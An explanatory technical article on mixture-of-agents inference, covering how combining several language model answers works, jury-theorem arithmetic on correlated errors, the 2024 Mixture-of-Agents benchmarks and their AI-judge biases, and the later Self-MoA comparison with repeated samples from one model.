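# Mixture-of-agents inference: what combining several AI answers adds, and whether the answers are independent

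## Combining several AI answers, and what independence would add

Mixture-of-agents inference (MoA) is a method of answering a question by combining several language model outputs. Models called proposers write candidate answers, and another model, the aggregator, reads the candidates and writes a new answer from them. The candidates may come from different models (Mixed-MoA) or from repeated sampling of a single model (Self-MoA). Repeated samples can differ because a language model picks each word partly at random.

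MoA is one of many methods that use test-time compute, which is computation spent answering a question rather than training the model. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides these methods into two groups. Parallel methods draw several candidate answers and keep one, while sequential methods have a model criticise an earlier answer and then revise it. MoA combines elements of both, since models write the drafts in parallel and the aggregator then reads and rewrites them. Models of late 2026 still have plenty to gain from test-time compute. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) cites leaderboard figures for Terminal-Bench 4, a set of tasks that an AI agent carries out at a computer's command line. If one success in five attempts counts as a pass, GPT-6 Astra scores 13.0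 points higher and Fable 5.1 scores 20.9 points higher.

Gaining those points requires being able to tell which of the five attempts succeeded. A method can generate candidates well but combine them badly, or the reverse. If it combines them by picking one, its highest possible accuracy is the oracle accuracy, which is the share of questions on which at least one candidate is right. Yang and colleagues write the accuracy of any real selector as the oracle accuracy times the share of questions with at least one right candidate on which the selector picks a right one.

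The second factor can matter a great deal. Yang and colleagues had five low-cost models each write three programs per task for 100 programming tasks, then compared ways of choosing among the same saved programs. When each model judged its own candidates, 376 of 500 submissions were correct. Running the programs on the examples printed in the task and keeping the one that passed the most gave 453 correct submissions. Part of the judges' shortfall arose because they sometimes returned no usable choice, and keeping the first available program in those cases recovered 61 submissions.

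### One question through selection and synthesis

A grade-school math problem from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) shows the two main ways of combining answers. A chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. How many gems does it hold? There are 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, so the total is 595. Du and colleagues gave the question to two copies of a language model. One copy set up the algebra wrongly, settled on 40 rubies by trial and error, and answered 225. The other answered 595.

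Selection returns one of the candidates, here either 225 or 595, so every selection rule would have failed if both had been wrong. A vote is currently tied at one each, and a rule that gives ties to the earlier candidate would return 225. A third sample could break the tie, or a ranking model could read both solutions and choose the one whose steps are correct.

Synthesis produces a new answer, which may match none of the candidates. In the procedure of Du and colleagues, each copy read both solutions and answered again. The copy that had answered 595 kept its answer. The other copy adopted the correct figure of 140 rubies but repeated part of its own mistake by also subtracting 35 from the emeralds, and it arrived at 560, a number in neither candidate. After one more round of reading, it answered 595.

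An aggregator can receive a correct answer and still write a wrong one. Selection shares that risk, but an aggregator can also introduce an error that no candidate made. Its advantage over selection is that it can produce a correct answer when every candidate is wrong. Suppose the candidates had been 560, with the right number of rubies but the wrong number of emeralds, and 805, which came from reading "35 fewer" as "35 more" but doubling correctly. An aggregator could take the 140 rubies from the first and the doubling from the second to reach the correct answer, 595.

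### How the method developed

The simplest predecessor of mixture-of-agents is self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They sampled one model many times, had it write out its reasoning each time, and returned the most common final answer. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning tend to agree on a final answer more often than mistaken ones do. With 40 samples per question, the method raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. The share of samples that gave the winning answer is also a rough measure of confidence, and this measure is also called self-consistency.

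Self-consistency only selects among answers from one model, whereas *LLM-Blender* (Jiang, Ren and Lin, 2023) combined answers from different models. Eleven open models answered each instruction, a trained ranker compared the outputs in pairs, and a second trained model merged the top three into a new response. The study used several models because none dominated. Vicuna, the most frequent winner, produced the best response on only 21% of 5,000 instructions. In the same year, Du and colleagues had copies of a model read and answer one another over several rounds, a procedure called debate. Three copies and two rounds scored 85% on grade-school mathematics, against 81% for a majority vote and 77% for a single answer, though debate requires extra rounds of generation.

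In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned reading and rewriting into a general method that uses proposers and aggregators stacked in layers. The name resembles mixture-of-experts, which is a design within a single network, where a gating component weights the outputs of specialised sub-networks. Mixture-of-agents instead passes text between complete models.

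### Where a gain can come from

A panel of answers usually differs from a single answer in several ways at once, so when the panel does better, its variety may not be the reason. The most basic difference is that the panel includes more attempts.

More attempts raise oracle accuracy (the share of problems with at least one correct sample), sometimes by a lot. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on a set of mathematics word problems. Oracle accuracy rose from 82.9% at 100 samples to 98.44% at 10,000. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from choosing an answer by voting or with a reward model (a model trained to score answers) was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Correct answers were easier to identify in software tasks, because test suites can check every candidate. With 250 attempts,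 one model solved 56% of a set of real programming issues, up from 15.9% with one attempt.

Better judging narrows the gap to oracle accuracy but doesn't close it. Buvanesh and colleagues had two small models choose among 128 of their own answers. Even with a scoring method that improved on earlier ones, accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below oracle accuracy. They split the judges' ranking errors into random errors, which average out when judging is repeated, and systematic errors, where a judge keeps scoring the same wrong answer above the same right one. They estimate that as the judging budget grows, systematic errors make up 91% to 99% of the remaining errors, so asking the same judge again will repeat many of its mistakes.

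A different kind of gain comes from an aggregator that reads the candidates and corrects them. This gain is hard to isolate, because an aggregator that answers correctly after reading four wrong candidates might have combined parts of them or might have solved the problem from scratch. Du and colleagues report cases in which every copy of the model started with a wrong answer and the debate still ended with the right one, and they took these as a sign that debate does more than amplify a correct answer. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (Farmanfarmaian, 2026) supplied the missing control by giving a 4-billion-parameter model competition mathematics problems either with four candidate solutions or with none, under the same settings.

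| Correct candidates among the four | Aggregation | Fresh solve | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | 27.7% | 0% |
| Exactly one | 67.2% | 43.0% | 15.6% |
| Two or more | 88.7% | 59.7% | 96.0% |

Given four wrong candidates, the model still reached the right answer on 15.5% of problems, but it would have done better solving them from scratch. With two or more correct candidates, reading them was much better than starting over. A plain vote scored 7.3 points higher than reading them, though that lead is statistically inconclusive. A single correct candidate usually loses a vote, but an aggregator can in principle recognise it. In that case, aggregation's advantage over solving from scratch was not statistically significant, and the whole experiment covers one small model and 60 problems. Aggregation can also combine partial work. On an artificial task whose answer was the sum of two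 values, each supplied by a different wrong candidate, it scored 76.7%, while solving from scratch scored zero.

Correction also has a price, which Yang and colleagues put into a formula for a model that revises its own answers. Let $p$ be the accuracy before revision, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $d$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

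$$(1-p)\,r - p\,d,$$

so revision helps only while $p$ is below $r/(r+d)$. Take a model that is right 76% of the time, repairs 30% of its errors and spoils 10% of its correct answers. It gains 7.2 points, loses 7.6, and ends slightly worse off. The better the starting answers, the more a rewriting step has to lose.

The remaining source of gain is that models in a mixed panel may fail on different questions. Suppose two models are each right 76% of the time. If they miss exactly the same questions, their joint oracle accuracy, the share of questions that at least one of them gets right, is also 76%, and the second model gives a selector no additional correct answers. If their misses never coincide, at least one model is right on every question. If their misses are independent, both are wrong on 0.24 × 0.24 = 5.76% of questions, and the oracle accuracy is 94.24%. *When Does Combining Language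 Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) defines the joint failure rate, β, as the share of questions that every model in the pool gets wrong. No vote, ranking or routing scheme can achieve an accuracy above 1 − β.

Combining answers from nine different models may help because the models differ or simply because there are more answers. A comparison with a single answer cannot separate these effects. Isolating the effect of the differences requires a comparison with nine samples from one model, ideally the best of the nine.

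### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the classical result on the reliability of majority votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a version in which an odd number of voters choose between two options, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability $p$, greater than one half, and the voters are independent, meaning that learning whether some of them are right does not change the odds for the others. Under these conditions, the probability that the majority is right increases as the group grows, and approaches 1.

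Take nine such voters, each right 76% of the time, on yes-or-no questions. The majority is right when at least five of them are. The probability that exactly $k$ of nine are right is

$$\binom{9}{k}\,0.76^k\,0.24^{9-k},$$

where the first factor counts the ways of choosing which $k$ voters are right. The table gives the five winning cases, and beside them the same sum for voters who are right 80% of the time, which the next example needs.

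| Voters right | Ways | Probability at 76% | Probability at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 8.459% | 13.422% |
| 8 | 9 | 24.042% | 30.199% |
| 7 | 36 | 30.368% | 30.199% |
| 6 | 84 | 22.377% | 17.616% |
| 5 | 126 | 10.599% | 6.606% |
| Majority right | | 95.845% | 98.042% |

Nine voters who are each wrong on almost a quarter of the questions thus give a majority that is right about 95.8% of the time. Accuracy rises quickly as more voters are added. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) gives a standard bound under which the majority's error is at most $e^{-2n(p-1/2)^2}$ for $n$ voters who are each right with probability $p$. If each voter is right 76% of the time, this guarantees at least 99.9% accuracy with 53 voters. But if each voter is right less than half the time, a larger group makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

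Unanimity is even stronger evidence. All nine voters are right with probability 0.76⁹, or 8.459%, and all nine are wrong with probability 0.24⁹, about 2.6 in a million. Given that they agree, the chance that they are right is the first number divided by the sum of the two. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, write this as

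$$\frac{1}{1+(q/p)^K},$$

with $K$ the number of voters and $q = 1-p$. Here it comes to 99.997%, or one wrong verdict in about 32,000 unanimous ones. Agreement of this kind is rare, though. On more than nine questions in ten, at least one of these nine independent voters dissents, so a visible split among AI advisers is not in itself a sign that anything is wrong with the panel.

### When some questions defeat every voter

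Everything above assumes independence, which keeping the voters apart does not guarantee. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they may still have seen the same misleading evidence or share the same way of looking at a problem. Such common causes make their errors coincide. For language models, a likely common cause is training data, which overlap heavily, so two models that never communicate can still repeat the same false claim from the same web page.

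Change the example in one respect. On 5% of the questions, something defeats every voter, and all nine choose the wrong option. On the other 95%, the voters are independent and each is right 80% of the time. Each voter's overall accuracy is still

$$0.95 \times 0.80 = 0.76.$$

Anyone who tested the voters one at a time would see no difference from the earlier panel.

The last column of the table shows that the majority gets 98.042% of the ordinary questions right and none of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98.042%, or about 93.1%. That is 2.7 points below the independent panel. The gap may seem small, but adding voters cannot close it. As the panel grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% on the ordinary questions but stays at zero on the others, so its overall accuracy approaches 95% and never exceeds it.

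Unanimity suffers far more. The panel is unanimous and right on 0.95 × 0.80⁹ = 12.751% of all questions. It is unanimous and wrong on the 5% that defeat everyone, plus a negligible 0.95 × 0.20⁹, or about one question in two million, where nine independent errors happen to coincide. A unanimous verdict is therefore right with probability

$$\frac{12.751}{12.751 + 5.000} \approx 0.72.$$

When all nine voters agree here, their shared answer is less likely to be correct than the answer of a single voter asked alone, which is correct 76% of the time.

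Enlarging the panel makes this worse, as the same arithmetic for other sizes shows.

| Voters | Majority right, independent | Majority right, shared failures | Unanimous verdict right, independent | Unanimous verdict right, shared failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 85.5% | 85.1% | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| 5 | 90.7% | 89.5% | 99.7% | 86.1% |
| 9 | 95.8% | 93.1% | 99.997% | 71.8% |
| 15 | 98.7% | 94.6% | over 99.999% | 40.1% |

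Unanimous correct answers become rarer with each added voter, because someone is more likely to slip on an ordinary question. Unanimous errors stay at 5% of questions, so with fifteen voters they outnumber the unanimous correct answers. An eight-to-one vote among nine voters, however, is almost certainly right, because a dissent means the question isn't one that every voter gets wrong. This depends on the example's assumption that when voters share a failure, all of them fail. Real models would more likely have a high but not certain chance of error on a misleading question, so a single dissent would be weaker evidence that the majority is right.

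Aksu shows that shared causes permanently cap a majority vote's accuracy below 100% exactly when they can push voters' accuracy below one half. If a question only cuts each voter's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the panel needs more voters, but with enough of them it will still get the answer right. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar revised jury theorem for voters who are competent in most circumstances but not all. Larger groups are still more reliable, but the majority's accuracy levels off below 1, and "group performance in the limit is as good as the facts."

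Sasahara and colleagues note that repeated samples from one model are independent draws for a fixed question and fixed settings. But the probability of a right answer varies from question to question. When it is below one half on a yes-or-no question, taking more samples makes a wrong majority more likely. The vote split doesn't reveal this, because a panel that is 80% likely to be right and one that is 80% likely to be wrong produce the same pattern of splits. A model with an average accuracy of 76% may have many questions where it is usually wrong, or none. Combining different models avoids this problem only to the extent that they get different questions wrong.

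Voting can tolerate more wrong answers when a question has many possible answers than in the two-option example. If the errors scatter, the correct answer can win a plurality with well under half the votes, an assumption behind self-consistency. Two models can also both be wrong but disagree, which is a useful warning. That warning is lost when a common cause leads them to the same wrong answer.

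This is hard to see in the usual statistics. In the example with shared failures, any two voters are both wrong on 8.8% of questions, compared with 5.76% if they were independent. The error correlation is about 0.17, where 0 means independence and 1 means missing exactly the same questions. Few people would find that alarming. Chen proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a whole pool fails together. Another statistic, the effective number of votes, is the number of independent voters that would carry as much information as the correlated panel.

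The votes themselves can suggest whether the voters are independent. The panel with shared failures is unanimous on 17.8% of questions, compared with 8.5% for the independent panel. Sasahara and colleagues propose treating it as evidence of dependence when voters disagree less than independent voters of the same accuracy would. Easy questions also produce agreement, so the comparison must be adjusted for difficulty, which requires knowing the right answers to a good sample of questions.

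## The original Mixture-of-Agents experiment of 2024

Wang and colleagues tested whether several open models could beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best commercial model in June 2024, by reading and rewriting one another's answers. Each open model was weaker than GPT-4o on its own. Together, they beat it on a chat benchmark where another AI model picks the better of two answers. The researchers credited part of the gain to the variety of the models, but their tables only partly support that explanation.

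### Layers and the aggregation prompt

Each model in the first layer receives the user's question and answers it alone. Each model in the second layer receives the question and all the first layer's answers, then writes its own answer. Any further layers do the same with the previous layer's answers. The method needs no training and works with any model that accepts a prompt.

Let $x_1$ be the user's question, $x_i$ the text that enters layer $i$, and $A_{i,j}$ the $j$-th of the $n$ models in that layer. Then

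$$y_i = \bigoplus_{j=1}^{n}\,[A_{i,j}(x_i)] + x_1, \qquad x_{i+1} = y_i.$$

The plus sign joins two texts, and the symbol ⊕ places the layer's $n$ answers inside a fixed instruction, the aggregation prompt. So $y_i$ is a text containing the instruction, the answers and the original question, not an answer itself. Every model in the next layer reads this same text and combines the answers when it replies.

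The prompt instructs the model to write a single high-quality response based on the supplied answers. It also instructs the model to evaluate the answers critically, because some of the information may be "biased or incorrect", and not to simply copy them. The reply should be well structured and "refined, accurate, and comprehensive". The answers follow as a numbered list without the names of the models that wrote them, so an aggregator cannot give extra weight to a model with a good record unless it recognises the style.

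The last layer needs only one model because the user wants one reply. Extra answers are useful only in the earlier layers, where the models in the next layer use them as input.

The main system used six open models: Qwen1.5-110B and Qwen1.5-72B from Alibaba, WizardLM-2-8x22B from Microsoft, Llama-3-70B from Meta, Mixtral-8x22B from Mistral, and dbrx-instruct from Databricks. All six ran in each of the first two layers, and Qwen1.5-110B produced the final answer in the third.

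Suppose a user asks to talk about "Smooth", a song by Rob Thomas. Six models each answer the request separately, using six calls. Each model then receives all six answers and writes a new one, bringing the total to twelve calls. In the thirteenth call, Qwen1.5-110B uses the second set of answers to write the reply. Only the first six answers are independent of one another, because the other seven are all based on those six. A two-layer version skips the middle step and takes seven calls.

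Wang and colleagues took this request from their test set and published excerpts from one round of aggregation. Llama 3's answer described the song as a collaboration between Thomas and the guitarist Carlos Santana, and WizardLM's mentioned the song's twelve weeks at the top of the Billboard Hot 100. The aggregator, Qwen1.5-110B, included both facts in its reply and kept its own earlier description of the song as a blend of rock, pop and Latin music.

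### A win rate decided by GPT-4

The main benchmark was AlpacaEval 2.0, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. It has 805 instructions of the kind users typically give a chatbot. The tested model and a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, respond to each one. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two responses and outputs the probability that it prefers the tested model's. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and the baseline scores 50% by definition.

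AI judges of that period tended to prefer longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model itself to be concise, its win rate fell from 50% to 22.9%, and when they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. They corrected for this with a regression that predicts the judge's preference from three things:

$$P(\text{win}) = \operatorname{logistic}\big(\theta + \phi\,\tanh(\Delta/s) + \psi\,\gamma_x\big).$$

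Here $\theta$ is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The last term allows for some instructions $x$ being harder than others for the baseline. Because tanh flattens out, a huge length difference affects the prediction little more than a large one. After fitting the formula, they set $\Delta$ to zero and averaged the predictions over all instructions. The result, the length-controlled win rate, estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. With this correction, the same change of prompt moved the baseline model's win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%. Across 38 models, the win rate's correlation with rankings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

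### Results

Wang and colleagues published these results, with win rates in percent. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult user requests, with the answers also judged by AI. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scores answers out of ten.

| System | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoA, GPT-4o as last aggregator | 65.7 | 78.7 | 90.3 | 9.40 |
| MoA, open models only, three layers | 65.1 | 59.8 | 77.4 | 9.25 |
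| MoA-Lite, open models only, two layers | 59.3 | 57.0 | 71.3 | 9.18 |
| GPT-4o alone | 57.5 | 51.3 | 79.2 | 9.19 |
| WizardLM alone | 51.3 | 62.3 | 71.3 | 8.78 |
| Qwen1.5-110B alone | 43.9 | 33.8 | 56.4 | 8.96 |

On AlpacaEval 2.0, the open-model system beat GPT-4o by 7.6 points with length control and 8.5 points without it, so length control didn't create the lead. The cheaper two-layer version, with Qwen1.5-72B as aggregator, beat GPT-4o by 1.8 points.

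The mixture-of-agents systems did less well on Arena-Hard, where the open-model system finished 1.8 points behind GPT-4o and MoA-Lite only tied with WizardLM, one of its six proposers. On MT-Bench, the leading systems scored nearly the same. All these models are now several generations old, so the comparisons between them matter more than the scores.

### Preference and correctness

An AlpacaEval judge compares two responses to an instruction without a reference answer to check them against. In the "Smooth" example, it gave WizardLM's answer 0.99 and Llama 3's answer 0.00, although Llama 3's contained the fact about Santana that the aggregator later used to open its reply. The combined answer scored 0.99, the same as the best proposal. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, automatic judges may favour style over factual accuracy.

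Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, measured how strong this tendency can be. They took one model's Arena-Hard answers, altered them in different ways, and had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%. Compressing every answer, with instructions to keep all the factual claims, lowered it by 63%. Length control would presumably have reduced the second drop, but it doesn't address the first. Such a judge rewards comprehensive, well-structured replies, so some of the gain from MoA may come from an aggregation prompt that requests them.

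The length correction can also be inaccurate. As *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) explains, estimating the effect of length requires both long and short responses from each model, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this. The estimate is most likely to be wrong for systems whose responses are almost always longer than the baseline's, or almost always shorter. The correction lowered MoA's score by 13 points when GPT-4o was the last aggregator, so that score depends heavily on the estimate being right.

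Other judges might have ranked the systems differently. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five judge models on answers padded with extra text. Three preferred the padded version, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. A judge may also favour text from its own model family. If GPT-4 Turbo did so here, the bias would have helped GPT-4o, which the open models still beat. Dubois and colleagues found, however, that this bias is often smaller than the differences between models.

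Wang and colleagues also ran tests with known right answers. On four of these, covering mathematics, general knowledge, common sense and multi-step reasoning, a two-layer MoA beat the best single model on each by 1.0 to 2.8 points. In mathematics it scored 57.0%, against 54.4% for WizardLM and 50.0% for Qwen1.5-110B, the aggregator. So MoA does make answers more accurate, but these gains look modest next to the 10-point lead over WizardLM that a two-layer MoA with the same aggregator had on AlpacaEval. The gains are also measured against one answer from each model, and a plain vote among the six might have achieved as much with one fewer call.

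### Proposing well and aggregating well

Wang and colleagues built the method on their observation that a model tends to write better responses when it can read other models' answers, even those of weaker models. They call this collaborativeness. The table below collects their evidence from AlpacaEval, as length-controlled win rates in percent. In the second column of figures, the named model aggregates answers from all six proposers. In the third, it writes all six proposals and Qwen1.5-110B aggregates them. The main results do not include a score for dbrx alone.

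| Model | Alone | As aggregator | As proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-110B | 43.9 | 61.3 | 56.7 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 36.6 | 59.3 | 53.3 |
| WizardLM | 51.3 | 52.9 | 63.8 |
| Mixtral | 30.9 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| Llama 3 | 34.4 | 45.0 | 60.6 |
| dbrx | – | 41.5 | 55.1 |

Every model with a standalone score did better as an aggregator than alone, but for every aggregator except WizardLM the pool included answers from a stronger model, so these results don't settle whether weaker answers help. The last column gives better evidence that they do. Qwen1.5-110B scores 43.9% alone but reached 54.8% after reading six answers from Mixtral, which scores only 30.9%. Some of that gain comes from having any draft to read, since a single answer of its own raised Qwen1.5-110B to 47.8%. But Mixtral's six answers helped almost as much as six of its own, which raised it to 56.7%.

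Skill at proposing was quite different from skill at aggregating. WizardLM was the strongest model alone and the best proposer, but aggregating six answers raised its score by only 1.6 points. Llama 3 was weak alone and a poor aggregator, yet it was the second-best proposer. A good proposal apparently needs to contain useful material but doesn't have to score well on its own.

An aggregator can score lower than one of the proposals it receives. Passing on WizardLM's proposal unchanged every time would have scored about 51.3%. Llama 3, Mixtral and dbrx all received that proposal, but their rewritten answers scored lower.

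Wang and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores for each role. For every 10 points a model scored higher alone, the final score was about 5.9 points higher when it was the aggregator, but only 2.8 points higher when it was a proposer. The exact slopes are unreliable because there were so few models and the scores were so scattered. The stronger relationship for aggregators is consistent with the main results, where replacing the last aggregator with GPT-4o raised the Arena-Hard score from 77.4% to 90.3%.

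It also fits more recent work. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) found that adding agents changed the rate of invented or unsupported claims very little, while changing the aggregator had a much larger effect. Replacing Llama-3.2-3B with GPT-5.4-mini as the aggregator of the same proposals reduced factual contradictions from 0.148 to 0.044 per claim. Good proposals also helped, as Llama-3.2-3B made few factual contradictions when it aggregated proposals from GPT-5.4-mini.

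### Synthesis against picking one answer

To check whether the aggregator was just choosing the best proposal, Wang and colleagues had Qwen1.5-110B pick one of the six answers and return it unchanged. This ranker scored well below the aggregators that wrote a new answer, so Wang and colleagues concluded that the aggregators were doing more than selecting a proposal.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to selection. The ranker had to output only the chosen model's identifier, so it could not reason in writing, while the aggregator could write at length. A better ranker might have closed part of the gap. But synthesis can produce an answer better than every proposal. For a question about how to become an author, the judge gave the best of the six proposals 0.16 and the combined answer 0.33, which is still a probable loss to the baseline.

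They also examined where the aggregator's wording came from. For each question, they ranked the proposals by how many short runs of words each shared with the final text, then compared this with the judge's ranking. The correlation was positive but weak for all six aggregators, at no more than about 0.3, so the final text tends to resemble the better proposals slightly more. On average, Qwen1.5-110B's final text overlapped most with its own proposal, and next with WizardLM's, so some of the resemblance may come from the aggregator's usual style rather than the quality of the proposals. Overlap was also higher in the three-layer system than in the two-layer one, as expected when models keep rewriting the same material.

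Wang and colleagues adapted two debate methods to the same benchmark, which scored 53.5% and 47.6% after one round, compared with 61.3% for MoA at a similar price. Those methods were designed for questions with short, definite answers, so open-ended chat doesn't suit them as well. A fairer test would use tasks with checkable answers and give each method the same amount of computation.

### Cost and delay

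With one round of aggregation, a query cost about $0.0085 at May 2024 prices. A second round raised that to $0.0315, nearly four times as much, for about four more points on AlpacaEval. The cost rose faster than the number of calls, which went from seven to thirteen, because input text is also billed. In a two-layer system, one model takes six answers as input. In a three-layer system, the six middle-layer models and the final model each take six, for a total of 42.

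MoA-Lite cost about as much as GPT-4o. It scored about four points higher than GPT-4 Turbo for less than half the price. These comparisons depended on how cheap open models were relative to OpenAI's in 2024, so they are a poor guide to current prices.

Delay is harder to fix, because the last model cannot start writing until every model in the earlier layers has finished, whereas a chatbot normally starts displaying its answer almost at once. Models within a layer can run in parallel, so the wait is roughly the sum of the slowest model's time in each earlier layer. Wang and colleagues suggest using fewer layers, since the first aggregation brings most of the gain, or combining answers piece by piece. Together AI, where several of them worked, recommended the method in its announcement, *Together MoA* (2024), for offline processing, generating training data, and work where accuracy matters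 most. In 2025 the company trained small single models on MoA's output to get some of the benefit without running all the models.

### Six models or six samples of one

To separate the effect of variety from that of the number of answers, Wang and colleagues compared answers from different proposer models with repeated samples from one model. Every system had two layers and used Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator.

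| Proposals | Different models | One model sampled repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| 2 | 58.8% | 54.5% |
| 3 | 58.0% | 56.1% |
| 6 | 61.3% | 56.7% |

Going from one proposal to six raised the score by 13.5 points when different models wrote the proposals and by 8.9 points when one model wrote them all. On these figures, roughly two thirds of the gain with different models came from having more answers. Wang and colleagues write that scores rose with every increase in the number of proposals, but three different models scored slightly lower than two. Their main conclusion was that different models consistently scored higher than repeated samples from one model.

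The conclusion depends on which model supplies the samples. The 56.7% in this table matches Qwen1.5-110B's score as a proposer in the earlier table, so the samples evidently came from that model, which was only the third-best proposer of the six. Six samples from WizardLM, with the same aggregator and number of layers, scored 63.8%, which is 2.5 points above the mix of six models.

A lead of 2.5 points is not conclusive, because with 805 instructions the standard error of a win rate near 60% is about 1.7 points. The lead does cast doubt on the word "consistently", though. The mix did beat the other five single-model pools, and it scored about four points above the average of all six. Mixing therefore looks like a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which model proposes best, although sampling the best one repeatedly might do as well or better.

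An automatic search by Wang and colleagues suggested the same thing. The search could use any combination of the six proposers, and it replaced Mixtral and dbrx with two extra samples from Llama 3. The new mix scored 62.0%, slightly above the original, but half of the 100 problems used to guide the search came from AlpacaEval itself. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) reran the comparison with a stronger single proposer, got the opposite result, and also attributed the difference to the choice of model.

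## Self-MoA: repeated samples from one strong model against a mix of models

In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Transactions on Machine Learning Research, 2026), Princeton researchers Wenzhe Li, Yong Lin, Mengzhou Xia and Chi Jin reran the 2024 comparison. They proposed drawing all the samples from the strongest model available, a method they named Self-MoA. A mix of different models usually includes some weaker ones, which give the aggregator worse drafts to work from. The experiments tested whether the variety of a mix makes up for the weaker drafts.

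### Six samples from WizardLM

Li and colleagues kept the 2024 aggregation prompt, the aggregator (Qwen1.5-110B) and the benchmark (AlpacaEval 2.0). They gave the aggregator six samples from WizardLM, the strongest of the six models in the mix, instead of one answer from each model. Self-MoA's length-controlled win rate was 65.7%, against 59.1% for the mix, and both systems made seven calls per question. A three-layer mix scored 65.4%, practically the same as Self-MoA, but took thirteen calls.

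In the 2024 comparison by Wang and colleagues, the mix of models did better than repeated samples from one model. Li and colleagues noted that the 2024 paper doesn't name that one model, and conjectured that it was a weaker proposer than WizardLM. The 2024 scores for individual proposers support this conjecture, since they suggest the model was Qwen1.5-110B.

The size of WizardLM's advantage is less certain. It was 2.5 points in the 2024 figures and 6.6 points in the rerun. About half of the increase came from a higher score for WizardLM's samples and half from a lower score for the mix, which fell from 61.3% to 59.1%. The lower score is close to the 59.3% that Wang and colleagues reported for MoA-Lite, which had a weaker aggregator, but Li and colleagues list Qwen1.5-110B as the aggregator for both of their systems. Self-MoA's lead would be 4.4 points against the mix's 2024 score. On MT-Bench,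 its lead was very small, at 9.13 to 9.06.

The mix did surprisingly well given its members' individual scores. WizardLM alone had a win rate of 53.1%, while the six models averaged about 37%. Replacing WizardLM's samples with the mixed set therefore lowered the average win rate of the models writing the drafts by about 16 points, but lowered the final score by only 6.6.

WizardLM wrote the drafts behind the 65.7% score, and Qwen1.5-110B wrote the final answer. Li and colleagues also tested Self-MoA with the same model in both roles, using two fine-tuned versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B that led the AlpacaEval ranking at the time. When each model aggregated four of its own samples, one model's score rose from 76.7% to 78.5% and the other's from 72.4% to 75.0%. These gains are much smaller than WizardLM's 12.6 points. The Gemma models had less room to improve, but WizardLM's gain may also have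 come partly from having a second model write the final answer.

Another test replaced synthesis with universal self-consistency, in which a model reads the candidate answers and selects the one most consistent with the rest. Ordinary self-consistency can't handle open-ended chat, where no two answers match exactly. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

| How the system combined six candidates | Six different models | Six samples from WizardLM |
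|---|---|---|
| Most consistent answer | 53.8% | 60.2% |
| Synthesis | 59.1% | 65.7% |

WizardLM's samples beat the mix by about the same amount under both methods, and synthesis beat selection by more than five points with both sets of candidates. So the single proposer's advantage doesn't depend on the aggregator rewriting the answers. An AI judge decided these win rates, as in 2024.

### Three specialists and thirteen mixtures

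The second experiment used questions with known answers and models with different strengths, which should give mixing a better chance. Of the three small models, Qwen2-7B was best on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to mathematics. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, a 16-billion-parameter coding model, was best on CRUX, where a model works out the output of a short Python function or an input that produces a given output. Qwen2-Math-7B was best on MATH, a set of competition problems.

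Every system had six candidate answers. Li and colleagues tried thirteen mixtures, ranging from an even split to four samples from one model and two from another. They used Qwen2-7B as the aggregator for all thirteen. For Self-MoA, they took all six samples from the best model for each test. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| System | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B alone | 66.16 | 36.25 | 53.81 |
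| DeepSeek-Coder alone | 60.91 | 49.51 | 53.82 |
| Qwen2-Math alone | 54.36 | 27.88 | 69.57 |
| Mix: two samples from each | 67.89 | 42.88 | 64.38 |
| Mix: highest of the thirteen on each test | 68.90 | 47.00 | 67.62 |
| Self-MoA, same aggregator | 69.01 | 50.75 | 68.42 |
| Self-MoA, best model also aggregates | 69.01 | 52.62 | 69.80 |

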